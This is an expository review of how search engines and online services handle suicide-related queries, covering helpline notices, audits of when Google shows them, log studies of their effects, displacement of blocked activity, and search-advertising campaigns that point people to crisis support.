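# Blocking or redirecting: how search engines, chatbots and AI agents respond to requests that bear on suicide and violence

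## Blocking, redirection and friction, and how their effects are measured

Search engines, chatbots and AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks such as browsing, buying or sending messages) receive requests that bear on suicide or violence. Some come from people in danger, a few from people who pose a danger to others, and many from people who are neither. The companies that run these services have to decide in advance how the services will respond. Search engines have faced this problem longest, and much of the evidence comes from them.

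Blocking means refusing what the person asked for, by returning no results, giving no answer, taking no action, or denying access to a site or account. A teenager who types a self-harm term into Instagram's search bar and gets an empty page has been blocked. Redirection means offering something else at the moment of the request, such as a helpline, a counter-message or a safer answer. A search engine redirects when it shows a crisis line's number above the ordinary results for a phrase about wanting to die, though the person can still scroll past it. Friction is anything that slows or interrupts a request without forbidding it, such as a warning page, a confirmation or a delay. Someone who clicks on a search result for footage of an attack may first see a page asking whether they want to go on, and can watch the footage after one more click.

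A helpline notice is a box above the search results that gives a crisis line's contact details. Google's general name for such boxes is Onebox. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) lists COVID-19, suicide, child exploitation and elections among the subjects for which Google uses them.

Services often combine these responses. When a search term is clearly associated with suicide or self-harm, Instagram shows no results and points to helplines, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Google filters child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of its results and, in some countries, adds a warning with links to therapy. Such combinations are harder to evaluate, because if behaviour changes after a service introduces a block and a helpline message together, either could be the cause.

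Instagram also alerts parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager tries several such searches within a short time. This is an example of escalation, which means passing a case to someone else, whether a trusted contact, a human reviewer, emergency services or the police.

### Who makes these searches

McClelland, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Web-Based Support for Suicidal Ideation in the Scottish Population*, evaluated a website of videos by people who had lived through suicidal thoughts. They used search terms to sort visitors into five groups:

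- people with suicidal thoughts who were not looking for support
- people looking for support for themselves
- people whose friend or relative had told them of suicidal thoughts
- people who suspected such thoughts in a friend or relative
- the curious, and professionals

The sorting was based on the wording of the search, so each person's group was a guess. The website also asked some visitors why they had come, and 52 gave a reason. Of these, 24 were thinking about suicide, had a plan or doubted that they could keep themselves safe, and 8 wanted to help someone else. The sample is too small and self-selected to give the true proportions, but it confirms that the groups exist.

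A search query can reveal little about the person who typed it. *Accessing Suicide-Related Information on the Internet* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2013) analysed search records from 2006 that the internet company AOL had released. Of the pages that people opened after a search containing the word "suicide", 30% were entertainment (music, films, an adult website), 18% were scientific information and about a tenth gave details of methods. One single-word query led people to support organisations 130 times, scientific information 69 times and pages about methods 24 times. The web has changed a great deal since 2006, and so have these proportions, but the same words can still come from a student, a frightened parent or a person at risk.

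A single searcher can also have several purposes. In *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes*, an interview study, young people in the community described searching with mixed, unclear or changing aims. They wanted to make sense of their feelings, and they looked into suicide as an idea while also looking for help. Some said they searched out of curiosity. In *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths*, Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues (2026) collected search terms from 196 people who had used British mental health services and had gone online in connection with their own suicidal thoughts. Of these, 107 said they had been seeking help and 136 said they had been looking for methods. These figures add up to 243, so at least 47 people reported both.

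Umbach and colleagues point out that searches for CSAM can also come from survivors who want to report images of themselves, worried relatives and people following a news story. A harmless request that a system treats as dangerous is a false positive, and where real danger is rare, false positives can outnumber the true cases. Meta set its threshold for parental alerts at a few searches in a short period, openly accepting that some parents will get an alert without real cause for concern.

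### The chain of measures

Studies of these measures count events at different stages between what appears on the screen and the harm the measures are meant to prevent. The terms for the early stages come from advertising. An impression is one showing of a notice or advertisement. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. A conversion is a desired action after the click, such as calling a helpline.

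In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) report on an advertisement for a crisis line in the United States that they ran for 16 days in 2019. Google showed it 16,505 times, people clicked on it 664 times, and 101 calls followed. The click-through rate was 4.02%. Dividing calls by clicks gives a conversion rate of 15.21%, while dividing them by impressions gives 0.61%, so a reader needs to know the denominator before comparing two campaigns.

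The definition of a conversion matters as much, because whoever runs the campaign chooses it. In a later Australian campaign by the same team, spending more than two minutes on the website or downloading a file counted as a conversion. The conversion rate was 22.79% of clicks, but that figure and the American one measure different things. Clicks can also understate the effect of a notice, because a person can read a phone number on a laptop and dial it on a phone without clicking anything.

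The reissue rate is the share of sessions in which a person makes another harmful search after the first. It measures behaviour more directly than clicks do, but the absence of another search is hard to interpret. The person may have reconsidered, found what they wanted, or gone to another service. The rate also depends on who is searching at the time. In March 2025 an arrest in Denmark drew news readers to Google, and Umbach and colleagues think many of them probably made a single CSAM-related query and left. The data can't distinguish such sessions from those in which a person was deterred.

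The last link is actual harm: deaths, injuries, attacks and abuse. Almost no studies measure it. Deaths are rare compared with searches, and search companies strip identifying details from their records, so researchers can seldom connect a search to a hospital admission or a death certificate. The ethics committee that reviewed the Australian campaign did not class it as a clinical trial, because the campaign did not evaluate any effect on health.

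Search volume is a poor proxy for suicide deaths. Bojanić and colleagues compared monthly search volume in Great Britain from 2011 to 2022 with monthly suicide deaths among mental health patients and in the general population. Only 18 of their 448 tests found a significant correlation, and in some of those, higher search volume was followed two or three months later by fewer deaths. National totals cannot show what a search means for the person making it, but these results are a reason not to treat a fall in searches as evidence of a fall in deaths.

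### Three kinds of study

In a randomised trial, people are assigned by chance to receive a measure or not, so a later difference between the groups is probably an effect of the measure. Onie and colleagues randomised only the page that people reached after clicking an advertisement (a general page or one for their age group). Their trial can therefore compare those pages, but it cannot show what would have happened without the advertisement.

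A log study examines records of what people searched for and clicked on. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) used this method to study helpline notices. A log study can cover millions of searches at little cost, but people who saw a notice may already have differed from those who didn't.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. If the reissue rate falls by six percentage points where a new warning appears and by two where none does, the estimated effect is a fall of four points. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new warning. Umbach and colleagues checked this assumption before comparing nine countries where Google had changed its CSAM warning with five that had no such warning.

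### Net effect and displacement

None of these designs, applied to one company's records, shows what people do after they leave. Displacement is the movement of a blocked or deterred person to another source, wording, account or tool. A short formula brings it into the account:

harm averted = D × (1 − s × h)

D is the harmful activity that the measure stops, s is the share of it that moves elsewhere, and h is the harm of that activity elsewhere relative to its harm on the original service. The unit is the harm of one search on the original service.

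Suppose a search engine stops 100 harmful searches, but 40 of them move to an unmoderated site, where each does 1.5 times as much harm. Those 40 searches now do as much harm as 60 did before, so the net gain is equivalent to preventing 40 of the original searches (100 × (1 − 0.4 × 1.5) = 40). The search engine's own records would show a gain of 100.

The gain disappears when s × h reaches 1. If the new place is no more harmful than the old one, displacement can at most cancel the benefit, even if everyone moves. If the new place is 1.5 times as harmful, blocking does net damage once more than two thirds of the activity moves there. If it is four times as harmful, the threshold is a quarter.

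Researchers often have to assume a value for s. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions*, a review of cost-effectiveness studies, covers three that estimated the effect of making suicide methods harder to access. One assumed that every prevented death would happen by other means, one assumed a small amount of substitution, and one assumed none. With h at 1, full substitution reduces the benefit to zero and no substitution leaves it unchanged, so the assumption can determine the result. The review adds that someone who survives may still make an attempt later if the underlying problem is left untreated.

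The formula also leaves out part of the benefit of redirection, since a person who calls a helpline and gets help may gain more than they would from just avoiding one search. It also omits the harm that false positives do to people whose harmless searches are blocked.

### Why restriction works offline

The case for blocking draws much of its support from research on means restriction, which makes suicide methods harder to reach through physical barriers at particular places or limits on dangerous products. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies and concluded that several kinds of restriction work. The best evidence that restriction reduces total suicides, and not only those by the restricted method, comes from national bans on one class of hazardous product. Overall suicide rates fell by 7%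 to 45% after these bans.

Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because the reviewers had not registered a protocol in advance or explained which studies they left out. Findings on whether people switch to other methods also differ by the kind of restriction. After 13 countries removed one hazard from homes, suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and stayed level in three.

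*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of restrictions at particular places to measure displacement directly. Deaths at those places fell by 91%. At nearby places of the same type, deaths barely changed (the ratio of deaths after to before was 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.38). At places of a different or unspecified type, the ratio was 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58), so some displacement is possible. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers had found a rise at other sites, but one older study accounted for most of it, and a longer follow-up by that study's team found no such change.

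Too and colleagues found no detectable change in suicides by all methods combined. Deaths by the restricted method fell by 23%, but in some of the places studied that method accounts for only about 5% of suicides. There, the fall would lower total suicides by little more than 1%, which is far too small to detect when the estimate's interval runs from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports a similar gap for another group of restrictions. Deaths by the restricted means fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, while the overall suicide rate fell by a median of only 0.09. The paper finds little evidence that people substituted other methods, but the overall rate varies so much that some substitution could go unnoticed.

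*Restricting access to methods of suicide* (2007) gives several reasons why people do not simply choose another method when one is blocked. Suicidal impulses are often brief, the availability of a method can affect both whether an attempt happens and whether the person survives it, and only a minority of long-term survivors of serious attempts later die by suicide. Too and colleagues add that a place may have a reputation or a personal meaning that nearby places lack. Delay saves lives under these conditions because reaching an alternative takes effort, and the crisis may pass first.

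Part of this could apply to information. *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods* (2010) distinguishes physical access to a method from its "cognitive availability", roughly how readily it comes to mind, and concludes that limiting either can help where substitution is unlikely. However, its discussion of cognitive availability mainly concerns media coverage, and substitution is easier in a search than on a journey, because another query takes seconds and copies of a page can sit on many sites. The next source may also carry no helpline notice, so both s and h could be higher than they are offline.

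Unlike a physical barrier, a blocked search can also deprive people of help. For *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, Bojanić, Kenworthy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 English clinicians. All of them regarded researching methods as a risk, and some feared that it could shorten the time between a thought and an attempt. Many had also seen patients, especially those with little support offline, find company and hope in online communities. A block that is too broad would cut those patients off from these communities.

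## Helpline notices above suicide-related search results

Google first showed a helpline notice for searches about suicide in the United States on 31 March 2010. It already had a notice for poison control, which followed an email from a mother who had struggled to find the emergency number after her daughter swallowed something, according to Google's *Helping you find emergency information when you need it* (2010). Employees with experience of suicide in their own lives then proposed a similar notice. The company contacted the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline and worked out which queries should bring up its number, according to Good Morning America's *Google Suicide Search Feature Offers Lifeline*. eSchool News reported in *‘Suicide’ query prompts Google to offer hotline number* (2010) that the notice took precedence over the ordinary links and was more prominent than an advertisement.

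In November 2010 Google extended its emergency notices to 13 more countries, though some got only the notice for poison control or emergency numbers. The British version gave the number of Samaritans, a charity that runs a 24-hour helpline.

The basic design has changed little. In July 2022 Google switched the American notice to 988, the new national crisis number, and its chat service. In 2023 it announced that ready-written text messages, which searchers could send to someone they trust, would appear below the helpline (FOX 29, *Google to add pre-written text prompts to suicide-related search results*). The same year it began working with ThroughLine, a New Zealand organisation that connects people with helplines, to show crisis notices in more places (Google, *Connecting Millions More People with Helplines with ThroughLine New Zealand*).

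### When the notices appear

Google does not publish the rules that trigger a notice, so three communication researchers, Mario Haim, Florian Arendt and Sebastian Scherr, have tested them with software that imitates a person searching. The software opens Google, types a term picked at random from a list and records whether the notice appears. The researchers use separate lists for potentially harmful terms, such as questions about ways to die, help-seeking terms, such as questions about overcoming suicidal thoughts, and unrelated words. The unrelated words did not trigger the notice in any of their audits.

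*Abyss or Shelter?*, by Haim, Arendt and Scherr, reported the first audit, conducted in Germany in February 2015. Google showed the notice after 11% of help-seeking searches and 25% to 31% of harmful ones. Each simulated user saw it either every time or never, and neither the first search term nor the time of day explained the difference. The only explanation that fitted was a random element in Google's system, but the company did not answer the researchers' questions. If Google was withholding the notice from a random share of searchers, it had a control group for measuring the notice's effect, which outside researchers have lacked.

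*Equal access to online information?* (Scherr, Haim and Arendt, 2019) found that in July 2017 the helpline notice appeared after 92% of harmful searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia, but 36% in Japan, 22% in Germany and none in Canada. When the team repeated the test in March 2021, Canada had caught up with the other English-speaking countries, and Germany, Japan and South Korea had risen to around 90%. The notice still never appeared in Sweden, South Africa or Bahrain.

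Language accounted for much of the remaining difference. For Scherr, Arendt and Haim, in *Algorithms without frontiers?*, the software ran equivalent searches in several languages from the same places:

| Place | Language of the search | Notice after harmful terms | Notice after help-seeking terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 100% | 68% |
| United States | Spanish | 94% | 25% |
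| Canada | French | 99% | 62% |
| India | English | 100% | 68% |
| India | Hindi | 13% | 0% |
| India | Telugu | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore | English | 100% | 69% |
| Singapore | Mandarin or Malay | 0% | 0% |
| Hong Kong | English | 92% | 32% |
| Hong Kong | Cantonese or Mandarin | 0% | 0% |

In nearly every audit, people who asked for help were less likely to see a helpline than people who asked about ways to die. The exact rates are less certain than they appear in the table. When the team repeated the English searches two weeks later, the rate for help-seeking terms had dropped from about 68% to 37% in Canada, India and Singapore but had not changed in the United States. The paper does not explain the drop. Either Google or the test changed that month, so a single week's figures are an unreliable guide to a whole year.

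Small changes in wording also affected whether the notice appeared. *Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing*, by Arendt, Haim and Scherr, reports on 55,307 German-language searches run in April 2019 for seven well-known people who had died by suicide. Some searches gave only the name and others added the word "suicide". None of them brought up the notice, although searching for "suicide" alone in Germany and Switzerland did so about half the time. This is a serious gap, because suicides can rise after news of a celebrity's death. However, the searches were not run just after such a death, when Google might respond differently.

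Later that year Haim, Scherr and Arendt, in *How search engines may help reduce drug-related suicides*, found the same weakness in the United States. Harmful terms brought up the notice 99.7% of the time. When the software added the name of a drug, the rate fell to 25%, even though the longer query may point to a more definite plan. Adding an irrelevant everyday word instead reduced the rate to 52%. These results suggest that Google was matching queries against a list of phrases, since an irrelevant word would probably not have had such an effect on a system that interpreted their meaning. Google may since have improved on this. In a slide presentation, it described using a language model called MUM to recognise more of the ways people search about suicide.

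Other search engines showed notices less often than Google. In March 2021 Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues, in *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, tried ten queries, each in English and Spanish, on three engines. Google showed helpline information for 11 of the 20 queries (55%), Bing for 7 (35%) and DuckDuckGo for 2 (10%). No engine showed a helpline in either language for the one query that expressed hopelessness without mentioning suicide or a method.

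All of these audits predate the AI-written summaries that Google began placing above many of its results in 2024. They cannot show whether a notice still appears above a summary, or what the summary contains when there is no notice. A new audit would have to record both, because a summary can answer a dangerous question without the searcher opening a page.

### How readily a notice should appear

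Arendt and Scherr, in *Optimizing Online Suicide Prevention*, argue that search engines should show the notice far more freely, because a false alarm costs much less than a miss. Their reasoning can be put as a simple condition. Let p be the probability that the searcher is at risk, B the average benefit of the notice to someone at risk, and C the average cost of showing it to anyone else. The notice is worth showing when

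p × B > (1 − p) × C

If a helpline notice helps a person at risk a thousand times as much as it burdens someone who isn't, it is worth showing even if only one searcher in a thousand is at risk. The burden is plausibly tiny, since a person who doesn't need the notice can scroll past it. Scherr and his co-authors acknowledge that companies may see other drawbacks, such as users' discomfort, worries about privacy and lost advertising space. By the same reasoning, blocking a search or alerting a parent requires a much higher probability that the searcher is at risk, because a mistake would do the searcher more harm.

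Arendt and Scherr also propose making the notice easier to trigger at times of higher risk. They tracked American searches for one method-related word from 2009 to 2016 and found peaks in spring, on Sundays and Mondays, and on New Year's Day, which matched known peaks in suicidal behaviour by that method. The word also has innocent meanings, so some of the peaks may have other causes. If C is as small as they believe, there is little reason to make the notice harder to trigger at other times.

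The argument is weakest at B, because there is little evidence that the notice helps people at risk. If it has no effect on them, no value of p justifies showing it.

### The claim that notices raise calls by about 10%

The claim comes from one sentence in a November 2010 blog post, in which Google wrote that the Lifeline had reported "a 9 percent increase in legitimate calls" since the notice appeared in April. The post did not give the number of calls, define a legitimate call or specify the comparison period. It also left out how call numbers had been changing before April and whether the Lifeline had received other publicity at the same time. The notice could have had no effect if calls were already rising by 9% a year, or an effect larger than 9% if they had been falling.

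The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Google's British announcement that month, *Help for those searching for information about suicide* (2010), dropped the word "legitimate" and presented the 9% as a result of the feature. Scherr and his colleagues wrote in 2019 that Google had "estimated" the increase, although Google had only passed on the Lifeline's report. In their paper on drug-related searches, Haim and colleagues cited the same blog post as showing that the notice increases calls. The team's paper on the 2021 audit more cautiously calls the figure anecdotal.

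A better estimate may still be possible, because Google introduced the notice in different countries at different times. Canada, for example, gained it between July 2017 and March 2021. If Canadian helplines kept daily call records, researchers could use a difference-in-differences method to compare the change in calls there with the change in a country where the notice stayed the same. They would need Google to provide the exact date the notice was introduced in Canada.

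### What search logs show

The main study of what people do after seeing a notice, by Cheng and Yom-Tov, used two sets of records from the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The first contained all Bing searches from November 2016 to August 2017, with the pages Bing displayed and the pages people opened. The second covered both Google and Bing and came from users of a browser toolbar who had agreed to share their logs. At the time, Google showed helpline notices in all four places, while Bing showed them only in the United States and the United Kingdom.

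According to the study's abstract, displaying notices was not associated with a change in later suicide searches (P = .42). But that P value comes from comparing people who clicked on a notice with people who didn't. Of those who clicked, 38.6% searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't.

This comparison cannot measure the effect of showing a notice. People who read the helpline number and then phoned, or who reconsidered, count among those who did not click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more open to help than the rest, or in greater distress. The published test statistics imply that only about 780 of the 49,950 people (1.6%) clicked. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is therefore wide, running from about five percentage points fewer repeat searches among those who clicked to two points more.

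Cheng and Yom-Tov tested the display of notices directly. They used a regression on some 20 million observations to predict whether a person would click on a given page in the results. The estimate for display is 9.3, with a standard error of 34, which is so imprecise that it is compatible with a huge increase, a huge decrease or no effect.

The estimate for display is imprecise because of how Bing used notices. The study includes only queries of the kind that trigger a notice, so almost everyone in the United States and the United Kingdom saw one and almost nobody in Hong Kong or Taiwan did. The regression therefore cannot separate the effect of the notice from the effect of living in one pair of places rather than the other. If the estimates for display, Hong Kong and Taiwan all rose by ten, and the model's constant term, which applies to all four places, fell by ten, the changes would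 cancel out in each place and the predicted clicks would barely change. The estimates for Hong Kong and Taiwan are as imprecise as the one for display, also with standard errors of 34, and more data of the same kind would not help.

A comparison of Google and Bing users in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where only Google showed notices, comes closest to having a control group. In Hong Kong, 75.0% of Google users searched about suicide again, compared with 69.6% of Bing users. In Taiwan, the figures were 75.5% for Google and 80.1% for Bing. Neither difference is statistically significant.

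The samples are very small, however. The percentages suggest groups of about 28 Google users and 23 Bing users in Hong Kong, and about 188 and 156 in Taiwan. With groups that size, the rate of repeat searches on Google could be anywhere from 13 percentage points lower than on Bing to 4 points higher in Taiwan, and from 19 points lower to 30 points higher in Hong Kong. The two engines also attract different people and return different results. In the United States and the United Kingdom, where both showed notices, Google's users were three to five percentage points more likely than Bing's to search again.

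This study did not detect an effect of the notices, but it could easily have missed a useful one. If a notice persuaded one searcher in 50 to call a helpline, repeat searches would fall by at most two percentage points, which is well within all of these ranges.

The same imprecision weakens the study's conclusion that notices do no harm. Cheng and Yom-Tov recommend keeping them, partly because earlier research had found that they draw people's attention. That is reasonable because notices are easy to show, but the recommendation does not rest on a demonstrated benefit. The study also does not rule out that other forms of help on the same page could work, and Onie and colleagues found that people clicked on a crisis-line advertisement even though a notice probably appeared above it.

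A fall in repeat searches could be a bad sign. People whose first query used some of the most explicit phrases were less likely than others to search for methods in the following week. Cheng and Yom-Tov suggest that these people may have found what they wanted, or may have harmed themselves.

### The results below the notice

Most people in the study went on to the ordinary results. Among those who clicked on a notice, 83.7% also clicked on another link, compared with 91.5% of those who did not. The content of the results therefore matters at least as much as the notice above them.

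Trained coders sorted the pages that Bing displayed most often in each place. Most were about preventing suicide, except in Taiwan, where 15.0% of displays were prevention pages and 13.8% were pages that encouraged suicide or described methods in detail. In every place except the United Kingdom, the harmful pages received a larger share of clicks than of displays.

The share of prevention pages in the results was the only factor associated with later searches for help (hazard ratio 1.18, P = .002). If the share entered the model on a scale from 0 to 1, as the study defines it, people who saw only prevention pages searched for help over the next seven days at a rate 18% higher than people who saw none. A more realistic change in ranking, from 40% to 60% prevention pages, would correspond to a rise of about 3%.

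Prevention pages may not have caused even this small difference. Search engines choose results to fit the query, so a person who is already looking for help will see more prevention pages and is also more likely to look for help again. The model adjusts for words in the first query, but those words are only a rough guide to what the person intends. A larger share of prevention pages was also associated with slightly more searches for methods (hazard ratio 1.01). The ratios for the other types of page were higher, from 1.04 to 1.08.

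There is still a good case for demoting harmful pages, because people can't open results that don't appear. Borge and colleagues argue that removing or demoting these pages would probably do more than posting a helpline number. They point out that decades of research link exposure to suicide-related content with suicidal behaviour, while the benefit of online prevention messages remains unproven. In their test, 7% of Google's results encouraged suicide or discussed ways to do it, compared with 19% on DuckDuckGo and 22% on Bing. Queries about particular methods brought up more harmful pages on DuckDuckGo and Bing, and were also less likely to bring up a helpline.

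Search engines can also steer people through the searches they recommend. Bing recommended searches for some of the English queries. Of these suggestions, 44% pointed towards self-harm or harm to animals, mostly after queries about methods, and 56% pointed towards support, after general queries about suicide. Search companies produce these recommendations themselves, unlike the pages on other people's websites, and can remove them without removing any results.

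### Ofcom's study and rules

The United Kingdom now regulates both helpline notices and the search results below them. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the country's communications regulator, Ofcom, oversees search services as well as social media. In January 2024, Ofcom published a study it had commissioned on how easily search engines lead to harmful material.

For *One Click Away*, Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues entered 30 search terms on self-injury, suicide and eating disorders into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and AOL in March 2023, through a connection that made the searches appear to come from Manchester. Of the 37,647 links they collected, 22% led to material that celebrated, glorified or gave instructions for one of these behaviours. The share was also 22% among the first five results. Overall, it was 12% for suicide, 25% for self-injury and 29% for eating disorders. Image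 searches produced half of all the harmful material.

These figures describe results for terms the researchers chose, not what a typical searcher sees. Some terms were ordinary phrases, but others were code words from online communities that promote self-harm, and the code words produced the vast majority of the harmful results. The team also switched off the explicit-content filter in its web searches. Two coders judged each link, and for suicide they agreed only 63% of the time before the team settled their disagreements. Still, the results show, as the notice audits did, that a list of obvious phrases will miss people who use other words.

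According to *Ofcom fires warning shot to search engines on self-harm content*, a trade-press report from early 2024, the findings were to feed into a consultation on codes of practice for protecting children. The Act requires search services to minimise the risk that children encounter content that encourages suicide or gives instructions for it. Ofcom's code on illegal content recommends that large general search services show searchers of all ages crisis-prevention information, including a helpline, in response to both general queries about suicide and queries about methods. Companies may use other measures if these meet the same legal duties.

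A rule of this kind can determine whether a notice appears, and a regulator could check compliance from outside using automated audits like those of Haim, Arendt and Scherr. To learn whether the notice leads anyone to contact a helpline, Ofcom would need call records or a trial in which a search engine varies what people see.

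## Search advertisements that lead to suicide support

A charity can buy an advertisement on Google's results page to reach people who search about suicide. It gives Google a list of keywords, a few lines of text and the landing page that opens after a click. Google shows the advertisement when someone types a keyword or something close to it in meaning, so a short list can cover many phrasings. The charity pays Google only when someone clicks the advertisement.

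Advertisers on Google can choose which searches bring up their advertisement, what it says and what kind of help it offers, whereas Google alone decides when its own helpline notice appears and what it contains. Advertisers also get totals for showings, clicks and conversions. The Australian psychologist Sandersan Onie told The BMJ in 2023 that some risky searches had brought up no helpline number, and that he had wondered whether the advertisements around the results could point people to help. Advertisements can also offer something other than a phone call, which could matter for people who have not sought professional help. *Using Optimised Google Ads Campaign to Reach those Under the Radar* (Onie and Larsen, 2024) cites an estimate that such people account for 50% to 60% of those who die by suicide. But an advertisement disappears when its budget runs out. Campaigns against extremism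 also use search advertisements.

### The cost of a call

Onie and colleagues ran an American campaign in 2019 that used 28 keywords. Thirteen were explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts, seven were methods or places, four were requests for help, and four were related to suicide without mentioning it. The landing page offered little besides a link to the national helpline. The advertising cost an average of $13.57 for each of the 101 calls that followed, which implies total spending of about $1,370, or $2 a click, excluding the cost of answering the calls.

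Each call that the advertisement caused may have cost more than $13.57. Google's notice gave the same helpline's number and probably appeared above the advertisement much of the time, so some of the 101 callers might have phoned anyway. The cost per additional call would be about $27 if half of them would have done so, and about $136 if nine tenths would have.

Onie and colleagues could not estimate q because they did not know when the notice had appeared. They argue that the advertisement was useful either way, because callers had skipped the notice if it was there and would not otherwise have sought help if it wasn't. But someone who saw both may only have chosen between two routes to the same number. The advertisement may still have persuaded some people by explaining that the helpline was anonymous and open at all hours.

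Even $136 could be good value if calls help. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible support, including nine of telephone helplines. Except for one online forum, the telephone and text services consistently reduced distress and suicidal thoughts, though the evidence is mostly about short-term effects. The review excluded studies that identify people by their Google searches, because it was unclear whether the searchers had suicidal thoughts. People who call after clicking on an advertisement may therefore differ from the callers in these studies.

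### The Australian campaign

The March 2022 campaign was for people who were thinking about suicide but not in immediate crisis. Its website offered personal stories, calming activities and descriptions of what happens when someone contacts a support service. Twenty-one people with experience of suicide helped choose the keywords and content, according to the research centre CRESP (2023).

Google showed the advertisements 120,881 times, and people clicked 6,227 times. Of these clicks, 1,419 led to a conversion, at about US$13 each. This is close to the price of an American call, but conversions here included more than calls. Downloading something, opening the list of support services, or following a link to call one counted, as did any visit of more than two minutes, even if the person had left the page open and walked away.

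In the randomised comparison of landing pages, the age-specific pages had a lower conversion rate than the general page among people who had made low-risk searches (20.3% against 23.9%). There was no clear difference for the other searches. The study had no comparison group without advertisements, and the researchers did not record whether visitors were suicidal or follow their health afterwards.

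Onie and colleagues suggest running a campaign in some regions and not others, to see whether more people seek help and fewer die. An effect on deaths would be hard to detect. In a region with 100 suicides a year, chance alone can move the total by about 20 in either direction, so a campaign might have to prevent a fifth of the deaths before its effect could be detected in a single year. Calls to a helpline are far more common. By counting all calls from each region, not only those that followed a click, researchers could see whether advertisements add calls or merely divert them from the notice. In *To Meet Them Where They Are*, Onie (2025) again called for a way to link such campaigns to outcomes in the whole population.

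### Differences by type of search

The Australian team sorted its keywords into four lists. Low-risk keywords were about distress or problems such as loneliness and debt, with no mention of suicide. High-risk keywords were statements of suicidal thoughts or intent, help-seeking keywords were requests for help with such thoughts, and means-specific keywords were about suicide methods.

| Type of search | Showings | Clicks | Click-through rate | Conversions | Conversion rate (of clicks) |
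|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 108,219 | 5,530 | 5.1% | 1,209 | 21.9% |
| High-risk | 3,369 | 118 | 3.5% | 37 | 31.4% |
| Help-seeking | 9,079 | 575 | 6.3% | 171 | 29.7% |
| Means-specific | 223 | 4 | 1.8% | 0 | 0% |

People who stated suicidal thoughts clicked on the advertisements less often than either people who asked for help or those who made low-risk searches. Once on the site, however, they were more likely to engage with it than the low-risk group. These differences offset each other, so about 1.1% of showings led to a conversion in both the suicidal-thoughts and low-risk groups. Low-risk searches made up nearly 90% of all showings, so the campaign's overall results provide little information about people who had stated an intention to die.

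The results are even weaker evidence about people searching for methods, who may be in the most danger. Four clicks are too few to estimate how often such visitors engage with the site. Even if half of them normally did, there would be a one in 16 chance that none of the four would. A follow-up paper reports that ads for these searches were shown only 11 times and clicked once. The paper suggests that few people make such searches, that people who are planning suicide look elsewhere, or that the keyword list missed the words they use. The first explanation fits poorly with the findings of Bojanić and colleagues, because most of the British patients they heard from said they had looked for methods online.

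That follow-up, *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024), tested the wording of the advertisements. The March advertisements had not used the word "suicide" because some advisers thought it would put off people who did not see their thoughts as suicidal, though other advisers wanted to name the subject. In August 2022 the team ran matching advertisements that mentioned suicide or suicidal thoughts. The click-through rate fell from 5.1% to 2.8% for low-risk searches, but rose from 6.3% to 8.9% for help-seeking searches and from 3.5% to 4.9% for high-risk ones (P = .052).

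For high-risk searches, the share of ad showings that led to a conversion nearly doubled, from 1.1% to 2.1%. Judging by the percentages, the higher figure represents only 19 conversions. The campaigns also ran five months apart, so something other than the wording could have changed the results. Still, advertisers can easily apply the finding by writing different text for each list of keywords.

In other campaigns too, people whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts clicked on advertisements less often than people who searched for help. In Scotland, McClelland and colleagues recorded click-through rates of 5.3% for people who appeared to have suicidal thoughts but were not looking for support, 10.5% for people seeking support for themselves and 14.9% for people whose friend or relative had told them of such thoughts. The team also advertised on Facebook and Instagram, where the public can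 comment on advertisements, unlike on search engines. They stopped those advertisements after a week because people had posted comments encouraging suicide.

In the Scottish website's survey, the average rating of suicidal thoughts fell slightly, from 3.06 to 2.87 on a five-point scale. The 101 people analysed gave both ratings at the same time, the first from memory of how they had felt on arrival, and there was no control group. The paper gives a P value of .03, but its test statistic (t = −1.89, with 100 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about .06 in an ordinary two-sided test.

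The gap was widest in a campaign by the US Department of Veterans Affairs that encouraged veterans to make their homes safer. In *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans*, Teo, Rice and Newell (2026) analysed the campaign's advertisements, which were shown 1.85 million times. The click-through rate was 1.3% for searches about suicidal thoughts, 12.7% for searches about crisis lines and 30.0% for general enquiries about the department. Teo and colleagues conclude that safety advice does not suit someone in acute distress, and that advertisements for a crisis line would be better for searches about suicidal thoughts.

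They also recommend reaching other veterans through a "side door", by showing advertisements alongside searches about benefits and services. This advice is based only on clicks. A veteran looking for a clinic's address may have clicked because the link came from the department, and the data do not show whether anyone who clicked then made their home safer.

### From an advertisement to a counsellor

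In Japan, the non-profit organisation OVA has used search advertisements since 2013 to offer counselling by email. Its counsellors assess each person's risk and try to guide them to a suitable service, such as a clinic or welfare office. *Exploring New Directions in Suicide Countermeasures That Make Use of ICT* (2019) reports that advertisements for counselling have since spread across the country.

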